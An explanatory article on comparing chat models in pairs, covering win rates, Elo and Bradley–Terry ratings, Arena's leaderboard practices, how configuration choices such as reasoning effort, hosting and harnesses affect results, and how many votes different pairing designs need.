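# Comparing Frontier Chat Models in Pairs: Methods, and the Problem of Unlike Models

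## What a pairwise comparison of chat models is

Pairwise comparison is a method of evaluating chat models, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two models answer the same prompt, and a person or another model decides which response is better. With enough of these decisions, an evaluator can use fairly simple statistics to rank hundreds of models, even if many pairs were never compared directly. Developers use the method to test their own models against competitors. It is also the basis of Arena, the best-known public ranking of chat models.

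The models in such a ranking often differ greatly. A large commercial system that reasons at length before it answers may be compared with a small model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. Because the judge normally sees only the two answers, it is easy to tell which model won but much harder to interpret the win.

### Battles, verdicts and win rates

A single comparison, called a *battle*, consists of one prompt, a response from each of two models, and one verdict. The *verdict* is a win for either side or a tie, and it is given by a *judge*. When the judge is a person, the verdict is usually called a "vote". Suppose a user wants to write to a landlord about a broken boiler. One model drafts a short, firm email, and the other drafts a longer one that cites the tenant's rights. The user prefers the short one and clicks on it. This is recorded as a win for the first model, but the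 record does not include how close the decision was or what decided it.

Some evaluators use a fuller procedure. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its model of that name, describes one in which annotators first score each response from 1 to 5 and may label common kinds of failure. They then choose among five options, from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". Cohere shuffles the order of the two responses so that neither model benefits if annotators tend to favour the first one. It later merges "much better" with "slightly better" because the finer scale did not change how the models ranked, but it still offers annotators all five options because they make them more confident in their choices. A full evaluation uses 800 samples and about 65 annotators.

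A *win rate* is the share of battles that a model wins against a stated opponent or set of opponents. Ties need a rule, and Cohere's is the common one:

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

The rule for counting ties can change a model's win rate considerably. If a model wins 45 battles out of 100, loses 35 and ties 20, Cohere's formula gives it a win rate of 55%. Dropping the ties gives 56.3%, and counting only outright wins gives 45%. The last figure looks like a losing record, although the model won more often than it lost.

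A model's win rate depends even more on its opponent. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports pairwise win rates for a dozen models of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, beat the previous version of GPT-4 in 68% of their battles and Mistral 7B Instruct, a small downloadable model, in 90%, so it has no single win rate. Cohere addresses this by comparing every model with one fixed competitor, a *baseline model*. The other solution is a *rating*, a single number per model, fitted to all the battles at once so that the gap between two models' numbers predicts the win rate between them.

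### Why compare instead of scoring

Many requests to chat models have no answer key. A program can check the solution to an equation, but not whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. When Arena launched, it said it was using human comparisons because it is very hard to write a program that grades responses to open-ended prompts.

Raters compare pairs of responses instead of marking each one out of ten because people use such a scale differently, and even one person's standard drifts over an afternoon. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating dialogue systems, notes that an absolute score requires the rater to hold a consistent standard, while a comparison involves only the two items at hand. Chiang and colleagues had the same worry about their platform, where thousands of strangers would never share a grading rubric. *Which Prompts Make The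 Difference?* (2023) traces the pairwise evaluation of language models back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who set out a theory of comparative judgment in 1927.

People can make fewer mistakes when they compare items directly than when they score each one. This may seem surprising, because sorting a set of scores gives every comparison, so scores should contain at least as much information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, randomly assigned either to put a number on each item or to pick the larger item in each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. On distances between cities, the people who compared directly erred 17% of the time, and those who gave numbers erred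 46% of the time. Comparing was also faster, with a median time of 84 seconds against 305 for scoring. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads, so the argument that scores must contain at least as much information fails.

The gain was smallest, though, for rating advertising taglines, the task that most resembles judging a chat response. That task has no true answer, so "error" means that two people disagreed, and disagreement fell only from 31% to 29%. Each comparison also yields at most one bit of information, so comparing is better overall only when its noise is low enough.

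*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for professional translators. The same translators judged machine translations one at a time and side by side, and their agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they only picked the better of two translations, agreement rose slightly, from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese into English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English into German. The largest improvement, to 0.36 for German, came when translators saw both versions and marked the errors in each, which is more work than any public voting site asks for. Picking the better version cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

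When language models are the judges, the evidence for comparing in pairs is mixed. *QuRating* (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak judge by present standards, assess the writing style of documents. The model's rankings matched human judgments better when it compared documents in pairs (a rank correlation of 0.79) than when it scored them singly from 1 to 10 (0.61). But Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that model judges were easier to mislead when they compared responses in pairs. Adding surface features that a judge was known to favor flipped about 35% of the pairwise preferences, against 9% of the absolute scores.

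So the psychological argument for comparing has some merit, but for open-ended text it is weaker than usually claimed. The practical argument seems stronger. Arena reports more than 10 million users a month, which is too many people to train to apply a rubric, but any of them can say which of two answers they prefer.

A pairwise verdict records which response the judge preferred, but not how good either response was. A win between two excellent responses looks the same in the record as a win between two poor ones. Arena's original interface had a "both are bad" button beside the one for a tie, which captured a little of this missing information.

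### How the method reached chat models

Chatbot Arena went online on 24 April 2023 as a research experiment by PhD students at the University of California, Berkeley, and collected 4,700 valid votes in about a week. It rated models with the Elo system, long used in chess to turn game results into a number for each player. Its founders noted that Anthropic had already used Elo ratings in a paper on its own language models. Chatbot Arena was new in letting the public supply both the prompts and the votes.

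By December 2023, Chatbot Arena had over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was changing from Elo to the closely related *Bradley–Terry model*. This model gives each competitor one fixed strength and calculates the probability that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. The platform was later renamed LMArena, became a company in 2025, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its main text leaderboard, based on 9,241,799 votes.

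The procedure has hardly changed. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a user types a prompt, reads two responses from unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Users can also pick two named models to compare, but those votes don't count.

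Pairwise comparison takes two main forms. In one, people vote on responses to live prompts. In the other, the evaluator writes a fixed set of prompts, runs every model on it, and has a strong language model judge the responses. The two forms developed at the same time. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) printed the Arena ratings next to scores from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 graded single responses to 80 multi-turn questions. AlpacaEval, another benchmark from that year, had a model judge choose between each response and one from a baseline model.

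Live voting brings in new prompts that real users care about, but nobody can run the same vote twice. A fixed set of prompts with a model judge is cheap and easy to repeat, but the prompts may be unrepresentative or have leaked into training data, and the judge may be biased. Some comparisons mix the two approaches. Cohere, for example, has people annotate a set of samples that it has chosen.

### From a rating gap to a win rate

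Four invented models serve as an example. W is one developer's flagship, with a true rating of 1500. X is another developer's flagship, rated 1490. Z, rated 1450, is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run it. Y is a small, cheap model rated 1400. These ratings are assumed to be exact, although real ratings are estimates with a margin of error.

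If one model's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess. The formula is easier to understand as odds. A lead of *d* points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of zero means even odds. W leads X by 10 points, Z by 50 and Y by 100, so its expected win rates against them are 51.4%, 57.1% and 64.0%. Each row of the table below shows one model's expected win rate against the model in each column.

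| | against W | against X | against Z | against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (1500) | – | 51.4% | 57.1% | 64.0% |
| X (1490) | 48.6% | – | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Z (1450) | 42.9% | 44.3% | – | 57.1% |
| Y (1400) | 36.0% | 37.3% | 42.9% | – |

Adding rating gaps multiplies the corresponding odds. W's odds against Z are 1.33 to 1, and so are Z's against Y, so W's odds against Y are 1.78 to 1, which corresponds to its 64.0%. A rating system can therefore predict the result between two models that were never compared directly, provided that real verdicts follow the same pattern. These percentages include ties, which LMSYS counts as half a win and half a loss, so W's 64.0% could consist of 54 wins, 20 ties and 26 losses in a hundred battles.

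Gaps that look large on a leaderboard often mean only a small advantage in expected win rate. On Arena's November list, the top two entries, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 1,527 and 1,520. That seven-point gap gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51.0% against Argon. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, was much further down at 1,305. The formula gives Carbon an expected win rate of 78.2% against Granite, so Granite's expected win rate is still more than a fifth (with ties again counting half).

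Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to all four invented ratings would leave every cell of the table unchanged. Chiang and colleagues note this about the Bradley–Terry model and fix one model's strength at zero as a reference point for the others. A rating of 1450 therefore applies only within the pool of opponents, prompts and judges that produced it, and is not an absolute measure of quality. For example, GPT-4 Turbo led Arena's ranking in December 2023 with 1,217 points. In November 2026 the same version stood 284th, yet ahead of Granite, so its rating must have been at least 1,305. The model had not improved, but the opponents, the votes and Arena's way of fitting the scale had all changed.

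### In what ways the models are unlike

Arena puts very different systems on one list. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model qualifies as publicly available if its weights are open, developers can reach it through a paid interface, or it runs in a public app. W, X, Y and Z would all qualify, though they differ in at least five respects.

Size is the most obvious difference between models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that three versions of IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, joined the text leaderboard on the same day in September 2026. The same leaderboard includes an Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters. Y, the small model, differs from W in this way.

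Price varies even more widely. Arena lists Claude Fable 5 at high effort with a rating of 1,506 and a price of $40 per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is rated 1,475 and costs 21 cents per million. The Claude model costs roughly 190 times as much and, by the formula, would win about 54% of battles between the two.

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, with labels such as "high", "xhigh" and "max". The same model can have separate entries for different settings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, appears on the November list at 1,503 with high effort and at 1,496 without that label. More thinking also costs more. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had a median cost of 46 cents per task, compared with about one cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, and the two were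 four points apart.

Unlike the other models, Z is open, so a user can keep a copy, alter it and run it on private hardware. None of this is visible in Z's responses. W and X are the closest to a like-for-like pair, since both are flagships and only ten points separate them. But they come from different developers, who train on different data and make different choices about tone, length and what to refuse.

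## Deciding exactly which systems are compared

Each side in a battle is a *configuration*, meaning a model together with its version, host, system prompt, reasoning effort, tools and sampling settings. The name on a leaderboard identifies only part of the configuration. Two people who both use W may have chosen different levels of effort or be using versions released months apart, so W could win at different rates for each of them against the same opponent.

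A usable record of one side of a comparison might read: "W, version of 1 October 2026, developer's own API, no system prompt, default effort, no tools, temperature 1, at most 8,000 tokens of output." (An API is the paid connection through which other software sends prompts to a model.) Besides the model's name, this record lists seven settings that a reader would otherwise have to guess. With them, anyone can repeat the comparison, at least until the developer withdraws that version.

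### What a model's name leaves out

Developers often keep a name and change the model behind it. In March 2026 Arena attached the date 20260207 to an older entry for xAI's image model grok-imagine-image and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone who looked up the undated name before and after that change found scores for two different models. Names that contain "latest" are meant to move to newer models, so Arena dates those as well, as in gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210.

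Drift distorts a rating more than a win rate measured in one afternoon, because a rating pools votes from weeks or months. On 12 July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had been on three of those leaderboards since 10 June, so Arena discarded at least three weeks of votes. Arena gave no reason. A change to the model, a change in how Arena accessed it, or a fault in the data would explain the cut-off. Arena did not mention the main text leaderboard in its notice. The scores before and after 12 July are based on different sets of votes, although the model's name stayed the same.

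For an open-weight model such as Z, even an exact version does not fully identify the system, because many companies can host the model and they do not all run it the same way. One difference is numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only about 15 at four, so a host can save a lot of money by rounding the parameters. Rounding slightly alters the model's calculations and can change its answers. Arena includes the format in some model names. On the text leaderboard, the name of one 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model ends in "bf16", a 16-bit format, and the name of another ends in "nvfp4", Nvidia's four-bit format. These two models come from different generations, so a gap between their ratings would not isolate the effect of precision.

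Arena has not always treated the same model on different hosts as separate competitors. In September 2025 it gave ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 separate entries for ByteDance's own service and for fal.ai, a hosting company, because the hosting differed. Nine days later it began deleting battles in which a model met itself, which happened when Arena briefly served one model through two API connections. In that case it treated both connections as one competitor. In August 2026 it switched the scores of two other image models from fal.ai to the models' native services. None of Arena's notices about these changes includes the size of the difference between hosts, so it is hard to know how much hosting affects votes.

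Closed and open models can reach the same test by different routes. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on post-production work, reports that it runs the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models through their developers' own APIs, and the open-weight Qwen model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other hosts. Because the paper records this, a reader would know that the route might be the cause if Qwen did unexpectedly badly.

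A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's message. It can tell a model to keep answers short, use headings or sound friendly, all of which voters notice. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, the developer of a public model "may choose a system prompt for configuration". An undated version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that sentence. It is probably the later version, since it covers agent mode and Arena opened its agent leaderboard in June 2026. But it does not forbid the practice, and Arena may just have shortened the page. Neither version requires anyone to publish the prompt. A customer who calls W through the API with no system prompt may therefore get plainer answers than the ones W's rating is based on.

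Both versions require a developer that previews a model on Arena to confirm in writing that the public release will be identical. Meta's chat-tuned variant of Llama 4 Maverick would have failed this condition in 2025.

Sampling settings control how much chance goes into a response. At each step a model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

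p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here *T* is the *temperature*. If two candidates have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become 84% and 16% at 0.5, and 60% and 40% at 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes responses more varied. At any ordinary temperature, W's email to the landlord is one of many it could have written, so repeating the battle may reverse the verdict even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

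The output limit caps the number of tokens in a response. On many APIs a model's hidden reasoning counts towards the cap, so a limit that is ample for Y can cut W off mid-sentence. Evaluators of agents often fix these details together by pinning one version of the software that runs the model. *AgenticVBench* fixes the sampling settings, system prompt, output limit, retry rules and tool descriptions this way.

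Tools can matter more than any of these settings. Without web search, for example, W can only guess who won yesterday's election. Arena has a separate leaderboard for models with search, such as claude-opus-4-6-search. A developer's consumer app typically adds search, a system prompt and a memory of earlier chats, and it may switch between models during a conversation. The API supplies only what the caller asks for. OpenAI offers the model that ChatGPT uses through its API under "chat-latest" names, and Arena lists gpt-5.2-chat-latest separately from gpt-5.2. But the chat-latest entry still lacks the rest of the app, so its rating doesn't apply to ChatGPT as a whole.

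### Reasoning effort

Changing only the effort level can change a model's score considerably. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at three effort levels inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model passed 8 of 77 tasks at low effort, 14 at medium and 17 at high. Its average time per task rose from just under three minutes at low effort to just over six at high. A table that listed the model only as "GPT-5.5", without the effort level, could have shown a score of either 10% or 22%.

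Arena avoids this problem by listing effort levels as separate entries, but the labels don't share a common scale. On 25 September 2026 Arena added GPT-6 Sol at "max", Grok 4.7 at "xhigh" and Claude Opus 5.5 at "high", and readers can't tell from those labels which of the three thought the longest. An older entry for Claude Opus 4.5 does give a quantity, since the "thinking-32k" in its name refers to a thinking budget of about 32,000 tokens.

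*Studying the Frontier* (December 2025), Arena's broadest analysis of thinking, covers 139 models with ratings of at least 1300. Of these, 42 were "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and 97 were not. After adjusting for the style of the responses, Arena compared each model's rating on ordinary prompts with its rating on "expert" prompts, a small set chosen for difficulty. The median difference, which Arena calls the "expert advantage", was +15 points for thinking models and −9 for the others.

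That 24-point difference is modest. If a typical thinking model and a typical non-thinking model had equal ratings on ordinary prompts, the thinking model would win 53.4% of their battles on expert prompts, according to the formula from the previous section.

Individual models vary much more than this. Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking had the largest expert advantage, +85, compared with +52 for the same model with thinking. OpenAI's o1-preview, a thinking model, had −11. Grok 4.1 and the non-thinking Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on ordinary prompts, at 1465 and 1460. On expert prompts they scored 1440 and 1545, which raises Opus's expected win rate against Grok from 49.3% to 64.7%. The choice of prompts can therefore matter far more for a particular pair than whether the models are labelled as thinking.

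The 24 points also can't be attributed to thinking alone, because the thinking models were often newer and probably larger, and Arena's comparison cannot separate these causes. The non-thinking group includes many older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 family. It also includes Google's open-weight Gemma models, which lost between 33 and 70 points on expert prompts. Gemma must account for much of the gap at Google, where thinking models averaged +16 and the rest averaged −29. The expert advantage measures only the change between two sets of prompts, so a model with a low expert advantage can still be excellent on both.

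Comparing a model with itself is cleaner. The two entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Arena's November list are seven points apart, a difference of one percentage point in expected win rate. GPT-5.5, by contrast, more than doubled its passes on *EverydayBench*. The models and settings differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but we would expect it if extra thinking mostly helps with tasks that can fail outright, and many chat prompts do not need it.

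### Evidence from coding agents

The best measurements of how the software around a model affects its performance come from coding. A coding agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its system prompt and tools and controls what text the model receives at each step. Arena's code leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at "xhigh" effort as two separate competitors, one with the label "codex-harness" and one without it.

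HarnessTax, a September 2026 study by researchers from UC Berkeley and Arena, tested how much the harness matters. PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean-language summary, describes the design. The researchers ran seven models in each of three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the small open-source harness Pi. They took 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, and each of the 21 combinations attempted every task three times. They calculated the cost of every run from one price list dated 1 September, so that subscriptions and discounts would not distort the results. Changing the harness hardly affected how often a model succeeded, but the cost of similar results varied by up to a factor of five.

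For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.54 per solved task in Claude Code and $0.44 in Pi, according to the investor Tunguz (2026) in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*. Part of the difference comes from how much text each harness sends to the model. Fuentes Leone (2026), in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*, notes that Claude Code's first call contains ten times as much context as Pi's.

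The finding about cost is solid, but the one about success is weaker than it sounds. Tunguz rechecked the published results and found one significant difference among 42 comparisons, where chance would produce about two. However, he calculates that 90 attempts per combination could reveal only differences of roughly fifteen percentage points or more. A ten-point improvement in a model's success rate from a harness could easily have gone undetected.

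Other studies partly fill this gap. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a 40-fold difference in token cost between harnesses but a difference of at most eight points in pass rate. By contrast, *How good is your harness?* analysed results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the two benchmarks in HarnessTax, and found that picking the best harness gained about as much as picking the best model. *EverydayBench* also reports a large gap between harnesses, with GPT-5.6 Luna passing 25 of its 77 tasks in Codex and only 10 in Qwen Code.

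These results conflict less if a harness's effect depends on the model it runs. Liu and Han found that one harness, OpenCode, trailed by eight or nine points with one model and led by fourteen with another. An average over models would hide both differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* concludes that evaluators should treat the harness and the model as one unit, which seems right for agents. An ordinary chat battle has much less software around the model, so the software probably makes less difference to quality there. The price of an answer still depends on the configuration as well as the model.

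### Rules for matching unlike models

A full record shows readers which configurations were compared, but the evaluator still has to choose them. This is difficult when the models are as different as W and Y. Suppose the ratings of 1500 and 1400 are for their default settings, and other settings change the rating, price and waiting time as follows. All figures are invented.

| Model and effort | Rating | Price per answer | Time per answer |
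|---|---|---|---|
| W, lowest | 1440 | 3 cents | 8 seconds |
| W, default | 1500 | 10 cents | 40 seconds |
| W, maximum | 1515 | 30 cents | 120 seconds |
| Y, default | 1400 | 1 cent | 5 seconds |
| Y, maximum | 1445 | 3 cents | 20 seconds |

An evaluator could then match the two models by any of five rules, each of which answers a different question.

| Rule | Question it answers | Settings compared | W's expected win rate |
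|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its default | Which is better for a user who changes nothing? | W default, Y default | 64.0% |
| Each at its best | Which is better if cost and time do not matter? | W maximum, Y maximum | 59.9% |
| Equal price (3 cents) | Which gives the better answer for the money? | W lowest, Y maximum | 49.3% |
| Equal latency (10 seconds) | Which is better for a user who cannot wait? | W lowest, Y default | 55.7% |
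| Equal parameter count | Who makes the better model of a given size? | none available | – |

W goes from a clear favourite to a slight underdog, although neither model has changed.

Comparing systems at their default settings is the easiest rule to follow, and it suits readers who will use a product without changing those settings. Its weakness is that a default is a commercial decision, which the developer can change at any time. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran each model in its own developer's harness at the default effort on 10 October 2026, which was medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and low for GPT-6.1 Sol. If Y's developer made maximum effort the default, W's expected win rate would fall from 64.0% to 57.9%, and W's owner might reasonably object that Y had not improved.

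Running each model at its best removes that objection and is the natural choice for finding out what the technology can do. The meaning of "best" is less clear. One developer may let its model reason for an hour, and another for only a minute. An evaluator could also let Y write twenty answers and submit the best one. In the example, W at maximum effort costs ten times as much as Y at maximum effort. Someone with a single hard question might gladly pay that, but a company answering a million customers a month would not.

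For that company, equal price is the more useful rule. The price has to be per answer, since a model with cheap tokens can use so many of them that its answers are expensive. The amount chosen also matters. At ten cents, W can run at its default and wins 57.9% of battles against Y at maximum effort, but at one cent, W cannot compete. Because prices change, the evaluator also needs to use one dated price list throughout, as HarnessTax did.

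Comparing models at equal latency suits uses such as live translation or a voice assistant, where delay makes an answer worse. In *EverydayBench*, matching latency widens the gap between GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-6 Luna from six tasks to fifteen. At high effort, GPT-5.5 passed 17 tasks and Luna passed 23, but GPT-5.5 took about six minutes per task and Luna less than three. To finish in about the same time as Luna, GPT-5.5 must run at low effort, where it passed only 8.

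Speed also depends on more than the model. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, the same model took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long with the slowest harness as with the fastest. A host with better hardware can also make a model faster. On a voting site, the wait may affect the vote, and an evaluator can partly correct for this by adjusting for loading time. As with price, the evaluator needs to state the time limit. With twenty seconds instead of ten, Y could run at maximum effort, and W's expected win rate would drop from 55.7% to 49.3%.

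An evaluator can report price and speed and let readers apply their own limits, rather than settle on a single rule. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* does this by listing a score, an average cost per task and an average time per task for each agent. The drawback is that three columns do not give a single winner, which is what most people look for on a leaderboard.

Researchers comparing training methods would pair models with equal parameter counts, since a larger model normally has an advantage regardless of how well its developer trained it. This rule also helps people who want to run a model on their own hardware. It is fairly easy to apply to open-weight models, because their names often include the size. For example, qwen3.5-397b-a17b, on Arena's list, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts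 model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts.

An evaluator who matches models by size has to choose between total parameters and parameters used per token, because two models can be a fair match on one and not the other. Google's gemma-4-31b and gemma-4-26b-a4b are close in total size, so they need similar amounts of memory at the same precision. But gemma-4-31b uses all 31 billion of its parameters for each token, while gemma-4-26b-a4b uses only about 4 billion, so gemma-4-31b does nearly eight times as much calculation per token.

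The rule usually can't be applied to closed models, because their developers rarely publish a size. The names claude-opus-5-high and gpt-6-astra-max, for example, include an effort level but no size. Outsiders sometimes guess size from price or speed, but price includes the developer's profit margin, and speed depends on the hardware and how many customers share it. An app that passes each prompt to one of several models has no single parameter count.

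W is closed, so nobody outside its developer knows how many times larger it is than Y. Knowing would not help much, because W exists in only one size. To apply the rule, an evaluator would have to replace W with a smaller model from the same developer. That could usefully test how well the two developers train small models, but it would not be evidence about W.

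## Choosing which models to pair

After fixing the configurations, an evaluator has to decide which pairs to compare. W, X, Y and Z form only six pairs, so it is easy to run them all. The 427 models on Arena's November list form 90,951 pairs, and some are far more useful than others. There are five common designs for choosing pairs.

| Design | Which models meet | New pairings needed for a 428th model |
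|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | All of them | 427 |
| One baseline model | Each model and the baseline | 1 |
| Random pairs | Two models drawn by lot for each battle | No fixed number |
| Adaptive choice | The pair whose next vote should reduce uncertainty most | Depends on the votes so far |
| Near equals | Models with similar ratings | About 9 to find its place, then its neighbours |

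### How much one vote is worth

A vote is most informative when the result is hard to predict. If a flagship beats a model from three years ago, hardly anyone will change their opinion of either.

The exact amount follows from the formula that turns a rating gap *d* into a win probability *p*. A vote measures *d* well if *p* changes quickly as *d* changes, because otherwise very different gaps produce nearly the same results. This slope is c·p(1 − p), where c is the constant ln(10)/400. Chance also blurs each vote, and the variance of a single decisive vote is p(1 − p). The information in a vote is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

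information = [c·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = c²·p(1 − p)

For evenly matched models, p(1 − p) is 0.25, its highest value. For a pair whose votes split 90:10, it is 0.09, or 36% of the maximum, so 100 votes on that pair give as much information about the gap between the models as 36 votes on an evenly matched pair.

A vote carries the most information when the two models are equally strong, which is the usual argument for pairing near equals, but the loss is small until the models are very unequal. W beats Y 64% of the time, and a vote between them still carries 92% of the maximum information. For one model to win 90% of the time, it must lead by 382 points. On Arena's November list, at least 284 of the 427 models were within 222 points of the leader, and a vote between models 222 points apart would carry 68% of the maximum.

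### How many votes a pair needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that one model beats another more than half the time and, for simplicity, that there are no ties. By convention, the test should have a 5% significance level, so that two equal models would produce a false alarm in 5% of experiments. It should also have 80% power, so that it would detect a real difference of the assumed size in 80% of experiments.

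With *n* votes, the observed win rate between two equal models varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To keep false alarms to 5%, the evaluator declares a winner only if the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%, which is a distance of 0.98/√n. If the true win rate is *p*, the observed rate varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). It will pass the threshold 80% of the time if *p* is 0.84 of these standard deviations beyond it. Therefore

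p − 0.5 = 0.98/√n + 0.84·√(p(1 − p))/√n

and solving for *n* gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.84·√(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For W against X, this is (1.40/0.0144)², or about 9,500 votes. For W against Y, it is (1.38/0.140)², or about 100.

| Pair | Rating gap | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| X and Z | 40 | 55.7% | 600 |
| W and Z, or Z and Y | 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
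| X and Y | 90 | 62.7% | 120 |
| W and Y | 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

The number of votes needed to detect a gap between two models rises with the inverse square of that gap, so a gap one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many votes.

It takes few votes to find out which model in an unequal pair is better, but measuring the gap between them takes more votes than it would for an evenly matched pair. After 100 votes between W and Y, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about ±71 points, so Y could be anywhere from 29 to 171 points behind. Measuring the gap to within ±10 points would take about 5,000 votes. The same precision would take 4,600 votes for an evenly matched pair and 12,900 for one that splits votes 90:10.

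A few votes on a very lopsided pair can show which model is better, but they give a poor estimate of the gap between the models' ratings. Close pairs give a better estimate of that gap, though it may take thousands of votes to tell which model is ahead. An evaluator with 10,000 votes could use nearly all of them to find out whether W is better than X. For most users this would be a poor use of the votes, since even a clear answer would mean that W wins about 51 battles in 100.

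### Why the pairs must form a connected network

A rating system can compare two models that never faced each other, but only if a chain of battles links them. Suppose W battles only X, and Y battles only Z. The votes show that W is about 10 points ahead of X and Z is about 50 points ahead of Y. Adding 300 points to both Y and Z would leave these gaps unchanged, so the votes don't determine whether Z is better than W. Battles between one model from each pair, such as X and Z, would make all four ratings comparable.

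Wins between groups of models also have to go in both directions. If Z and Y lost every battle against W and X, the fitted gap between the two groups would grow without limit, because no finite gap corresponds to a win rate of 100%.

The smallest network that connects four models has three pairs, for example W–X, X–Z and Z–Y. It takes little data to build but is fragile, because the errors in each link add up. With 100 votes on each link, the estimated gap between W and Y would have a margin of about ±119 points. Using the same 300 votes to compare W and Y directly would reduce it to ±41. A good design needs enough links, and enough votes on each, that no rating depends on one long chain.

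### Every pair equally often

The most thorough design runs the same number of battles for every pair. It measures every win rate directly, so it does not need a statistical model to fill gaps, and it can show results that a single rating per model would miss.

The drawback is that the number of verdicts needed grows with the square of the number of models. Arena's 9.2 million text votes, spread equally over its 90,951 pairs, would give about 102 per pair, enough to tell W from Y but far too few to tell X from Z. The design also collects as many verdicts on pairs with an obvious winner as on close ones. It works well for a handful of models, or when a cheap model judge gives the verdicts.

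### One baseline model

In a baseline design such as AlpacaEval's, the evaluator compares every model with the same baseline on a shared set of prompts and ranks the models by win rate. A new model needs only one set of comparisons, however many models are already on the list.

Despite this saving, comparing two models through a shared baseline takes more votes than comparing them directly. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell W from X by their win rates against Z, which are 57.1% and 55.7%. Both rates contain chance error, so each model would need about 19,000 independent votes, or 38,000 in total, compared with 9,500 for a direct comparison. With a baseline 400 rating points below W, each model would need about 56,000. Using the same prompts for both models cancels some of this error, but a well-matched baseline still requires fewer votes.

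In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They had five model judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests and creative writing tasks. Each judge made 173,250 comparisons. They then used each model in turn as the only baseline and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs.

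With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from the middle of the field. The ranking based on it ordered only about 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full comparison. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with about 21 pairs ordered differently. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the field, was second worst.

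A baseline can be too strong, because if it beats every model on a prompt, the result does not show which of those models is better. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models. A very weak baseline has the same problem when every model beats it. Suppose 20 models face a baseline on one prompt. If 10 win and 10 lose, the result separates 100 of the 190 pairs among them. If 18 win and 2 lose, it separates only 36.

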